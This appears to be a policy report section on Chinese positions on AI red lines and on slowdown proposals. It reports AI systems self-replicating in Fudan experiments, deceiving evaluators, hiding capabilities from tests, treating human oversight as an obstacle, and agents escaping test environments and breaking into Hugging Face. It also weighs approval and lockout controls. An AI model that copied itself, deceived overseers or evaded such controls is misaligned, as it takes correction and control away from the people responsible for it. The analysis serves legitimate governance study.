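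Chen mostly fears that the wrong people will control AI. "Hostile forces" could use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours, and foreign intelligence agencies could use AI to collect state and trade secrets. He also worries that outsiders could take over the access that "lobsters", open-source agents that became hugely popular in China in early 2026, have to users' devices. His article is therefore the clearest case of blaming foreigners. It says Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber mark a new stage in cyber conflict, in which attack and defence are fully automatic and AI fights AI. It also accuses certain countries of using national security as a pretext for export controls and closed-source ecosystems. But ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a July Reuters report that Chinese regulators were considering their own limits on foreign access to the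 country's most advanced models.

Chen's silence about machines escaping human control is weak evidence that the leadership does not believe in the danger, because his ministry deals with spies and threats to the Party's rule, and he wrote about those subjects. Treating the article as an answer to the American calls for a slowdown is also risky. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, presents Chen's warnings alongside Beijing's dismissal of those calls, but Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) notes that Chen did not mention them and that there was no sign of coordinated timing.

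His concerns could lead to opposite policies. A minister who thinks American models endanger China's power stations has a strong reason to want a limit on models that can find and exploit software flaws, whether or not he believes that AI could ever act against humanity. He has an equally strong reason to want China to build such models first. Chen leaned towards building them when he asked readers to seize the initiative as well as hold the bottom line. As a remedy, Caixin's notice of the article highlights carrying out the 15th Five-Year Plan's reforms of the national security system and improving AI governance, which would strengthen China's defences without limiting anybody's training runs.

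### The *People's Daily* essay of December 2026

Two weeks after Qing Yuan's article, *People's Daily* published *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (Zhang Hongshi, 2026), an essay on making AI development safe and controllable. Zhang heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, a provincial institution, and wrote under his own name. He quotes Xi's demand for human control but does not repeat the warning about human survival. He mentions "system loss of control" once, alongside malicious misuse, as a cause of harm to public safety and ethics.

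He calls those harms "derivative" risks, and his examples of inherent and application risks are hallucinations, misused data and deepfakes. This complicates Arcesati's suggestion that Xi may have been thinking of unpredictable models when he spoke of "inherent" risks in July. An essay by a provincial scholar doesn't establish what Xi meant, but it shows that a writer in the Party's newspaper could use the same vocabulary and place loss of control outside the inherent risks, much as TC260 did in 2024.

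Zhang thinks the danger arises at every stage of a model's life, from collecting data to running the finished product, and that laws written for slower technologies no longer fit. He doesn't blame American companies, and he puts little blame on the lack of global rules. His remedies are therefore domestic and administrative. He wants companies to build safety assessment into their research, and high-risk systems to have close monitoring, audit records and a human backstop (人工兜底), meaning a person who can take over when the system fails. He also wants officials to enforce legal entry requirements for high-risk applications, which would regulate deployment but not limit training.

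Zhang proposes setting red lines through a "negative list" (负面清单), which Chinese regulators already use for foreign investment. The state lists what it forbids or restricts, and investors may do everything else. A negative list for AI could be a strict limit if it included, say, training a model that can copy itself without permission. But officials would have to think of each danger in advance, which is difficult because, according to Qing Yuan, nobody can reliably predict the technology's abilities. Zhang did not suggest what should be on the list.

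## Red lines signed by Chinese scientists

Zhang Hongshi named no entries for his negative list, but others in China had already proposed some. Since October 2023, Chinese scientists have signed five joint statements with Western colleagues at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), and in March 2024 they listed five red lines. The statements go well beyond anything Chinese officials have told an international audience, and one of the statements would allow outside experts to stop a training run.

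### How a red line works

A red line is usable only if people agree on what it forbids, who tests whether a system has reached it, and what happens when a system comes close. A rule that no AI may copy itself without permission covers only the first of these. If developers run the tests, they can choose easy ones, and if there is no agreed response to a bad result, they can report it and keep training.

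Red lines may prohibit an AI system's abilities, its actions or the conduct of the people involved. Most proposals concern the system, but a paper by Zeng Yi, Guan and colleagues on red lines against existential risk proposes constraining "related AI actors" as well. Zeng, the lead author, signed the 2023 pause letter.

Unlike a pause, which applies whether or not a model is dangerous, a red line affects a laboratory only when its model comes near the forbidden ability. Someone who believes that development is the greatest security can therefore support a red line without contradiction.

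The difference disappears if developers must show that a model will stay below the line and none can. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model in training can copy itself onto other computers. The laboratory has a test that detects this ability 95 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance that it still has the ability falls to about 1.2 percent (0.01 divided by 0.81). A regulator who accepts a 2 percent risk would let the training continue, but one who accepts only 0.1 percent would stop it.

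Now suppose that models learn to hide what they can do, so that the test catches only half of the dangerous ones. A model that passes would then still have an 11 percent chance of being dangerous, which neither regulator would accept. If every laboratory were in this position, the red line would become a pause until somebody invented a better test. The pause would stop the leading laboratories first, because their models would reach the line first, so it ought to appeal to a country that is behind.

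### The five dialogues

The first dialogue took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, contains the statement in English and Chinese. The signatories wanted any system that crossed a red line shut down at once, along with all its copies. They also wanted developers of the most advanced models to show regulators, both during training and before deployment, that the models would not cross the red lines. In the English version, developers should do this "to regulators' satisfaction", but in the Chinese version they must prove it to obtain the regulator's approval (以获得监管机构的批准), which sounds more like a licence to train.

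The statement did not list any red lines. Its conveners stressed different things when they presented it. Stuart Russell of Berkeley said that developers who could not demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." Andrew Yao spoke of working together for the "safe progress of AI", and Zhang Yaqin spoke of investing heavily in safety research.

The list came from the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five entries:

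- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** A system must not have the ability to replicate or upgrade itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Building a new system that is at least as capable also counts.
- **Power seeking.** No system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
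- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

The red line on deception supports the others, because a model that can fool its testers makes every other test less informative. The line on power seeking is the weakest, because the word "unduly" leaves nearly all of the judgment to whoever applies it. The signatories set a strict standard for copying, cyberattacks and deception by prohibiting the ability itself, so a model that could copy itself would cross the line even if it had never done so.

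The signatories also put the burden of proof on developers, who could meet it with "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". These standards differ so much that a regulator who accepted good test results would stop few training runs, while one who insisted on a mathematical proof might stop them all. To enforce the red lines, the signatories wanted governments to register large training runs and to deny market access to countries whose rules failed an international audit.

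Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* counted 24 signatories, 13 of whom worked in China. They met senior Chinese officials the next day. FAR.AI's *International Dialogues on AI Safety* reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement. That is encouraging, but it is the organisers' own account, and enthusiasm at a private meeting does not commit the officials to anything.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, drawn up in Venice in September 2024, proposes early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. A model below these thresholds would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above them would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. States "could require that independent experts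 approve" the case before any further training. This provision can turn a red line into a halt, although the word "could" leaves the choice to each state.

The Venice signatories also wanted an international body through which national safety authorities would agree on incident reporting, contingency plans and "tripwires", danger signs that trigger a pre-agreed response. They suggested verification through independent audits, software that logs what a developer does, and mechanisms built into AI chips. States might eventually use these to check one another's declarations of large training runs. China's Action Plan of the following year called on states to recognise one another's safety tests but included no way to check them.

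The Shanghai dialogue ended on 25 July 2025, the day before China published that plan. Its statement is more urgent than the earlier ones, because the signatories wrote that some existing systems had shown the ability and propensity to undermine their creators' control. They called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions AI must never take. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* describes these red lines as behavioural.

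Actions are easier to observe than abilities, and inspectors from two rival countries may be more likely to agree on whether a model did something than on whether it could. But a red line on actions is looser, because it would now allow a model that can copy itself but never has. Testers would have to trust that the model behaves as well in use as it did in the test.

The fifth dialogue, at the Royal Society in London in April 2026, was about people misusing AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The signatories expected non-state groups with minimal resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. The full text, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), does not contain the term "red line". The signatories asked governments and developers to set thresholds of cyber capability that trigger testing and delayed release, and to fix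 them in a "legal compact" rather than rely on voluntary promises alone. The delays are "not necessarily permanent" and matter most for open-weight models, which cannot be recalled once released. The signatories said the United States and China had a particular responsibility for coordination.

The 2026 text is more practical than the Beijing list, but it concedes a good deal. In 2024 the scientists wanted no AI system to be able to carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. In 2026 they wrote that some frontier systems could execute offensive operations and exploit flaws in every major operating system. They asked developers to let vetted defenders use those systems first and to check the identity of later users, rather than to shut the systems down, as the Oxford text would require once a red line is crossed. The signatories had moved from preventing the capability to managing who has it,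 although the Beijing line arguably still held, since a person has to start such an attack.

### The Chinese signatories

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* gives the names and posts for the first four statements. These are the main signatories from China:

| Signatory | Post listed | Statements, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Dean at Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute; Turing Award winner | Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
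| Zhang Yaqin | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research | Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
| Xue Lan | Dean of Schwarzman College, Tsinghua | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
| Fu Ying | None listed; former vice-minister of foreign affairs | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
| Zeng Yi | Professor, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Oxford, Beijing, Venice |
| Zhang Hongjiang | Founding chairman, Beijing Academy of AI | Oxford, Beijing, Venice |
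| Huang Tiejun | Chairman, Beijing Academy of AI | Beijing |
| Zhang Peng | Chief executive, Zhipu AI | Beijing |
| Li Hang | Head of research, ByteDance | Beijing |
| Tang Jie | Chief scientist, Zhipu AI | Venice |
| Zhu Yibo | Co-founder, StepFun | Shanghai |
| Wei Kai | Director of the AI institute at CAICT | Shanghai |

Yao and Zhang Yaqin also signed in London, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

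Most of the signatories are academics, and only a few run companies that train large models. Wei Kai's signature comes closest to an official one. He works at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry that helps write technical standards and manages the safety commitments Chinese AI companies signed in December 2024. His colleague Hu Naying also signed. Zhou Bowen, who directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the Shanghai dialogue but is not listed as a signatory, although two of his researchers are.

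### Three open letters

Some of the same people signed letters calling for other kinds of restraint. Zeng signed the March 2023 letter, which called for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Because of that threshold, a laboratory could tell whether the letter applied to it without testing any model for danger.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zhang Yaqin and Zeng both signed it. According to TechYes, the organisers kept the statement short, at 22 words in English, to avoid disagreement. It proposes no measures, so the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind could sign it and keep training larger models. The signatures are therefore evidence that the Chinese signatories feared this risk, but they don't show what the signatories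 would give up to reduce it.

The October 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute is much more demanding. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". Yao, Zhang Yaqin and Zeng were among the Chinese signatories. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports that the signatories had in mind systems that could outthink people at nearly every cognitive task, and thought companies might build them within a decade.

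This prohibition works like a red line that already puts the burden of proof on the developer, since it stands until the scientists are satisfied. It is also hard to apply because there is no agreed test for superintelligence. A laboratory could train towards it for years and maintain at every stage that it had not reached it. The statement also requires public buy-in but does not specify which country's public has to agree. A Chinese laboratory might cite official opinion surveys as evidence of public support, but these would not reassure many Americans.

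### Thresholds at Shanghai AI Laboratory

Scientists in Shanghai have tried to define red lines that a laboratory can measure. They started from Zhou Bowen's "45-degree law", which holds that safety should rise in step with capability, like a diagonal line on a graph. A strict reading would require a slowdown whenever safety fell behind, but Zhou presents the law as a reason to speed up safety work. Huo Fupeng, who heads a research centre at the state planning agency, publicly praised it in July 2025.

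*Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) adds a "yellow line", an early warning much like the Venice thresholds. The laboratory and Concordia AI included both red and yellow lines in their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025. It covers seven dangers: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between systems.

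The laboratory applied the framework to 18 models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). A model in the green zone needs only routine monitoring, while one that has crossed a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. Crossing a red line calls for suspending development, deployment or both, a response that no official Chinese text has attached to its red lines. The researchers found no model in the red zone. Several reasoning models had crossed the yellow line for self-replication and for deception, but no model had crossed it for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research.

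Seven months earlier, researchers at Fudan University, in the same city, had published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). They gave two open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, software tools for operating a computer and told them to copy themselves. The Llama system produced a live, separate copy in half the trials and the Qwen system in 90 percent. OpenAI and Google had reported the lowest level of self-replication risk for their own flagship models.

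On the red line against self-copying, the developers found almost no risk, one group of Chinese scientists found that models had crossed it, and another found at most a warning sign. They tested different models in different ways, and the Fudan team counted copying on a machine where the model already had full access, which is easier than breaking into someone else's. Each result may be sound, but if a treaty told states to shut down any system that could copy itself, without specifying a test, they would soon be arguing over whether the treaty applied. Pan Xudong, one of the Fudan researchers, later signed the Shanghai statement, which calls for red lines that outsiders can verify.

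More tests have followed since then. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), version 1.5 of the laboratory's report, narrows the study to five dangers. One is uncontrolled AI research, where it examines "mis-evolution", in which agents go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate set of frontier tests from Zeng's institute in Beijing. In August 2026 Concordia AI reported that the risk indices on its monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

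It is much less clear that crossing a red line changes what companies do. At the Seoul summit in 2024, Zhipu and other developers promised to define intolerable levels of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled these commitments, though compliance was patchy everywhere. Zhipu, now also known as Z.AI, has since made some progress. Its staff and Concordia AI's co-wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published in November. A developer that helps to write its own thresholds is more likely to use them, but it also has a reason to set them high.

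### Fang Binxing's four prohibitions

Fang Binxing drew a different set of red lines on 20 November 2026, at a conference on large models. He is a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and a professor at Guangzhou University, best known as the "father" of the Great Firewall, the system that filters China's internet.

Guangming Online's *如何给智能体划边界？院士谈人工智能衍生安全风险* (2026) reports Fang's concern that an agent, working as designed, could do something people neither expected nor authorised. In his account, even an agent without consciousness will treat human intervention as an obstacle and try to avoid it if its goal carries more weight than its constraints. Fang blames reinforcement learning in particular, because it rewards results and so weakens the constraints on how a model gets them. Western safety researchers have made similar arguments for years.

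He then paired four permissions with four prohibitions. An AI may:

- plan on its own, but not rewrite its ultimate goals;
- improve itself, but not approve its own evolution;
- use resources, but not form a self-expanding loop;
- call on tools, but not widen its own permissions.

These principles would be easier for a Chinese company to accept than the IDAIS list. Each starts by allowing something the industry wants, and they mostly forbid AI from making decisions without a person. At least in the published account, Fang stated what is forbidden but set no threshold, and he left out the other two parts of a working red line, someone to check compliance and a consequence for violations.

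### When agents do the research and people approve it

Suppose a laboratory hands most of its research to AI agents, which propose experiments, write the code, run the training and analyse the results to produce a more capable version of themselves. A person approves every step in advance. The scenario is plausible, since Zhipu, whose chief executive signed the Beijing list, hopes its next model will be "fully self-training".

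Fang's rule permits this almost in so many words. The AI is improving itself and people are approving its evolution.

The Beijing line is harder to apply. It concerns what a system is *able* to do without approval, so the laboratory would have to show that its agents could not carry on if the approvals stopped. It could do this by locking the agents out of the computers until somebody signs. It seems fairer to count the locks provided that they work, which is a serious condition because OpenAI's agents have escaped from closed test environments twice this year. A strict reader might object that the locks aren't part of the model, and that the model is able to improve itself whether or not anyone lets it. But on that reading approval could never make a difference, and there would have been no reason to mention it.

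The laboratory would still have a problem with the word "assistance", because the line requires both approval and assistance, and approving a plan does little to help carry it out. While human researchers do some essential part of the work, the laboratory can reasonably argue that they are assisting. It loses that argument as the agents take over that part too, even if people still approve every step. A laboratory in which people only approve would probably cross the IDAIS line but not Fang's.

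Both rules also depend on reviewers actually judging what they approve. If the agents propose 600 steps a day and four people review them for eight hours each, each step gets 3.2 minutes. Nobody can judge a change to a training run in that time, so the reviewers would probably ask another AI to summarise the steps and recommend decisions, and AI would come close to approving its own evolution. If each step got half an hour, the same four people could approve only 64 a day, and the research would go at about a tenth of the speed.

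Human approval, if taken seriously, therefore limits how fast AI development can go, though Fang did not present it that way. A company that followed his rule properly would fall behind a rival whose reviewers gave approval without careful checks. So even his permissive version, like a pause, is much easier to follow if everybody else has to follow it.

### Who is listening

Several signatories are in a position to advise the government. The Carnegie Endowment describes Xue Lan as an important outside adviser to the State Council, and names him, Fu Ying and Yao as central figures in the China AI Safety and Development Association, which is meant to advise the government and represent China abroad. Huo, the planning official, confirmed in July 2025 that institutions had founded the association with government support. The leadership also hears similar warnings from people outside the dialogues.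 Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, said three months later that an AI in charge of its own training could go beyond what humans can predict and control.

Some of the scientists' concerns have since appeared in official documents. Six months after the Beijing statement, TC260 described a future AI that copies itself and seeks power, two of the dangers on the list. In September 2026, TC260 wrote that AI already shows a "self-accelerating trend" that includes recursive self-improvement, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American group that campaigns for an international halt, so it has an interest in finding such signals, but it quotes the passage directly.

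This doesn't prove that the signatories caused the change. Replication and power seeking were standard topics in English-language research long before 2024, and TC260's drafters could have read about them there. Sheehan and Singer also treat version 2.0 of the framework as an account of how China's technical experts and policy advisers see the risks. If so, the framework and the IDAIS statements partly come from the same community. The overlap would show that these experts can publish their worries under an official name, but not that they have persuaded the leadership.

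The Venice signatories asked governments to recognise one another's safety frameworks and prepare jointly for emergencies, and the Chinese government's 2025 Action Plan has provisions on both. They also asked for early-warning thresholds, independent approval before further training, and ways for states to verify one another's claims. None of these is in the Action Plan or in Xi's 2026 speech. Writing in *Qiushi*, Qing Yuan called for "uncrossable" red lines but did not name any.

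Yao, Xue, Zhang Yaqin and Zhou also sat on the steering committee for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), whose priorities include assessing loss-of-control risk. In January 2026, Chinese and American scholars started a project in Beijing on a global consensus about AI guardrails, according to *Global research project on AI guardrails launched in Beijing* (Zhang, 2026).

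Scientists who sign a joint statement may also push for less than it calls for when they are at home. The Beijing statement of March 2024 called on developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Zhang Yaqin signed it, but in the same month, speaking for himself, he asked Chinese developers for 10 percent.

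## Why Beijing rejected the 2026 calls to slow down

The limits in the IDAIS statements would apply to every country's laboratories, but the most detailed American slowdown proposal of September 2026 also called for Washington to hold China back. The Chinese replies mix opinions on the pace of AI and on American policy, and most are much clearer about American policy.

### What Dario Amodei asked for

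On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". One reason was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next models. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He thought that a more capable swarm of agents that was no better aligned might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

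He used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators should confirm they had done so. He did not ask for a pause. He thought the 2023 pause letter made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. But he believed that even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

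His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do on its own. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with their governments' help where the law made this difficult. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The order was flexible, so American companies could start slowing down before anyone asked China to join.

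*Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the essay Amodei also wanted Washington to keep powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. He wrote that these measures could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (People's Daily, 2026), a *Global Times* report that the Party newspaper's website republished.

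Chip controls could cause China to fall further behind during a slowdown. Suppose, as a made-up example, that both countries' best models improve by 12 points a year on some scale, and that the American ones are 6 points ahead. If American companies slow to 8 points a year while chip controls slow Chinese companies to 5, the American lead grows to 15 points in three years. If both slow to 8, the lead stays at 6.

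The combination makes sense for an American company, which can slow down more safely if nobody is about to overtake it. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". That may have reassured Washington, but to Chinese readers it meant that the plan was for China to stay behind.

Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" within hours, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would take similar steps, according to Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026). The heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also agreed, according to Parekh's *'All Together Now' in AI* (2026). Two days before the essay, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had spoken against slowing down.

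The American government did not agree either. Castillo and Chan report that President Trump said "whoever wins AI, wins". *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China. Beijing was therefore responding to a private citizen whose own government had turned him down. Its replies are evidence of what it thought of his plan, but much weaker evidence of how it would answer an offer from Washington.

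### What the ministries said

The highest-ranking official to reply was Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, on 14 September. The ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*, includes the question. A Reuters reporter said that Amodei, Altman and Musk had called for a slowdown and that Amodei thought a Chinese advantage would endanger American national security, then asked for a comment. Guo could reply to either part or to both.

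In a three-sentence reply, he said that AI matters to the wellbeing of all humanity and that all parties should jointly promote its "open and inclusive development". He then made his remark about "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". He did not mention Amodei, chips or the pace of development. "Confrontation" and "vicious competition" fit the chip controls much better than the slowdown, which would make competition less fierce. "Fear-mongering" could refer to fear of AI or fear of China.

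News agencies interpreted the ambiguous remark differently. Xinhua presented it as a response to company heads who wanted to slow the technology down, and left out what Amodei had written about China. Castillo and Chan, writing for the Associated Press, presented it as a response to Amodei's call to curb China's AI. Faisal (2026) writes in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that the ministry dismissed the proposals as fearmongering designed to preserve American technological supremacy, but Guo's answer in the transcript contains nothing about supremacy.

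On 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay, the commerce ministry's spokesperson accused the United States of pursuing "technological hegemony and computing power monopoly", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The spokesperson was responding to three American security agencies, which had accused Chinese companies on 8 September of "industrial-scale" distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Stan presents the ministry's words as a reply to Amodei, but they came before his essay. The mistake is easy to make because the *Global Times* quoted them in its report on the essay. ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026), a summary of that report, correctly connects them to distillation.

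The statement is still useful because it shows how China would like to deal with the United States on AI. In the fuller Chinese text, the ministry says the industry is at a critical stage in which risks keep emerging (风险迭发). It mentions that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI, and offers "constructive and professional" discussions on the basis of equality and mutual benefit. It also promises countermeasures if the United States uses distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

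Amodei's plan included talks between governments, so it was compatible with part of that offer. But he also wanted the United States to widen its lead by denying China chips, and the commerce ministry could hardly have called that equality.

### The *Global Times* and its experts

Replies with less official authority were much more explicit. Castillo and Chan report that a *Global Times* editorial on 13 September described the essay as "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and called it a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Guo spoke the next day but did not adopt the editorial's language.

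The paper also interviewed scholars and industry figures. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst, found Amodei's argument contradictory because Amodei admitted that a global slowdown needed China's cooperation but also proposed restricting China's chips, computing power and models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic sells closed models and faces growing competition from open Chinese ones. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said technology companies have strong short-term incentives to make AI look more powerful and dangerous than it is. He argued that a company whose product seems likely to decide the future of civilisation becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation and makes it harder for others to enter the industry.

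On 18 September the Global Times published what it called an investigation, which concluded that the executives wanted to maintain their market dominance. Its main evidence was that their companies were still adding computing power, releasing new models and preparing to sell shares to the public. This gives fair reason to doubt that the companies had slowed down yet, but less reason to doubt that the executives wanted to, because Amodei had asked for coordination on the grounds that a company that slows down alone may lose its customers.

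The *Global Times* treated the whole plan as insincere, although Chinese commentators could have welcomed the American slowdown and condemned only the chip controls. A slowdown without the controls would have been good for China, because its laboratories could have caught up while their rivals waited. The newspaper may not have believed that the companies would slow down, or it may have seen that praising an American slowdown would invite questions about China's own pace.

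### The November essays

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, which set out five principles for American legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. The wait may grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Faisal adds that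 the company wanted the time to protect its model weights, clean up training data and fix more than 18,000 internal security issues. Altman wrote on the same day that OpenAI had also slowed its internal development, "at a real competitive cost".

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. For the sake of argument, he assumes that six more generations of Anthropic's model Claude will follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months, which is close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because researchers can keep working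 with the older models while they wait.

So the companies had made some sacrifice, though not a large one. A sceptic in Beijing could also point to Anthropic's shares, which rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. The rise makes the suspicion of a commercial motive harder to dismiss, though it does not prove that the delay was a marketing exercise.

### The Hong Kong forum

Two days later, on 2 December, several of China's senior AI experts discussed the essays at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) relays the *South China Morning Post*'s account of the discussion. The speakers addressed the proposals in more detail than Guo had.

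Gao Wen, director of the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and a member of a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said, "Development is paramount". He said regulators should not hinder AI "simply because of one concern or another" and should focus on making systems trustworthy. International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026) describes the panel's alternative to a slowdown as targeted safeguards.

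Gao would allow restrictions on systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. The "design limits" exception could cover almost any frontier model, because engineers do not design a model's abilities one by one and often discover them only when they test the finished model. A strict regulator could therefore use it to stop most of the training runs Gao wants to protect. He presumably meant something narrower, such as an agent that gives itself access its developers had withheld.

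The part about goals is clearer and resembles Fang Binxing's prohibition of two weeks earlier, but recursive self-improvement complicates it. An AI that designs its successor's training could give the successor different goals without changing its own. Gao's rule misses this case if it covers only systems that rewrite themselves. If it also covers successors, it applies to the process that Amodei wants to slow down, and the two men disagree less than it appears from the headlines.

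The panellists agreed that the industry is already dealing with recursive self-improvement. Xue Lan, who chaired the discussion, warned that the companies building the leading models may not know in advance when one of them will exceed the limits set for it. If developers cannot identify dangerous systems beforehand, a regulator relying on targeted safeguards will restrict those systems too late. A waiting period avoids this problem because it applies to every new frontier model, including those that seem harmless. Xue did not draw that conclusion in the published account, but his warning supports Amodei's approach more than Gao's.

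Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces, rather than powerful people with vested interests, to set AI's pace. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation. He said AI is an engineering system that people build, not an uncontrollable force of nature.

The comparison with aviation supports more restraint than Gong seemed to want. An aircraft maker has to satisfy a regulator before a new model carries passengers, however many airlines have ordered it. Regulators can also ground aircraft already in service, and China's was the first to ground the Boeing 737 MAX after its second crash in March 2019. Under similar rules for AI, market forces would still decide how much companies invested, but a model could not be released until it passed its tests. Aviation authorities mostly control the use of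 aircraft, though, and an AI can do damage during training, as OpenAI's agent did in September, so an equivalent rule for frontier AI would have to start earlier.

### Whether the danger is exaggerated

Three objections recur in these replies, and some of them would not apply to an equal limit that governments had negotiated and that came without export controls.

One objection is that the Americans exaggerate the danger. If they do, that weakens the case for any limit, however fair. But the evidence in the Chinese replies is mostly about motives. Liu may be right that companies profit from frightening people, but companies can also profit from true warnings, as smoke alarm makers do.

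Chinese commentators do not hold this objection consistently either. Liu himself said people should take the long-term risks seriously, and the Global Times accepted that there are legitimate safety concerns for the world to discuss. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, reports an expert's view that no winner of the race can escape AI's risks. In November, *Qiushi* itself published a warning about human survival. Because the Chinese government circulates such warnings at home, it can hardly reject a fair limit by claiming that the danger is imaginary.

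Beijing could still argue that the danger is further off than Amodei thinks. His most specific prediction is that a swarm might be capable of taking over the internet by some point between March and September 2027. If models are nowhere near that ability by then, the sceptics will have a better argument than any they made in 2026.

### Containment under another name

The *Global Times* had good evidence for its main objection, because Amodei had openly written that he wanted to widen the American lead. Xiang's charge of contradiction goes a little too far, because rivals can negotiate with each other while restricting trade. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed limits on nuclear missiles while Western countries still refused to sell the Soviet bloc advanced technology. But the Soviet Union could build its missiles without Western parts, whereas Chinese laboratories still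 depend on foreign designs for their best training chips. Export controls on chips therefore already limit frontier training in China but not in America.

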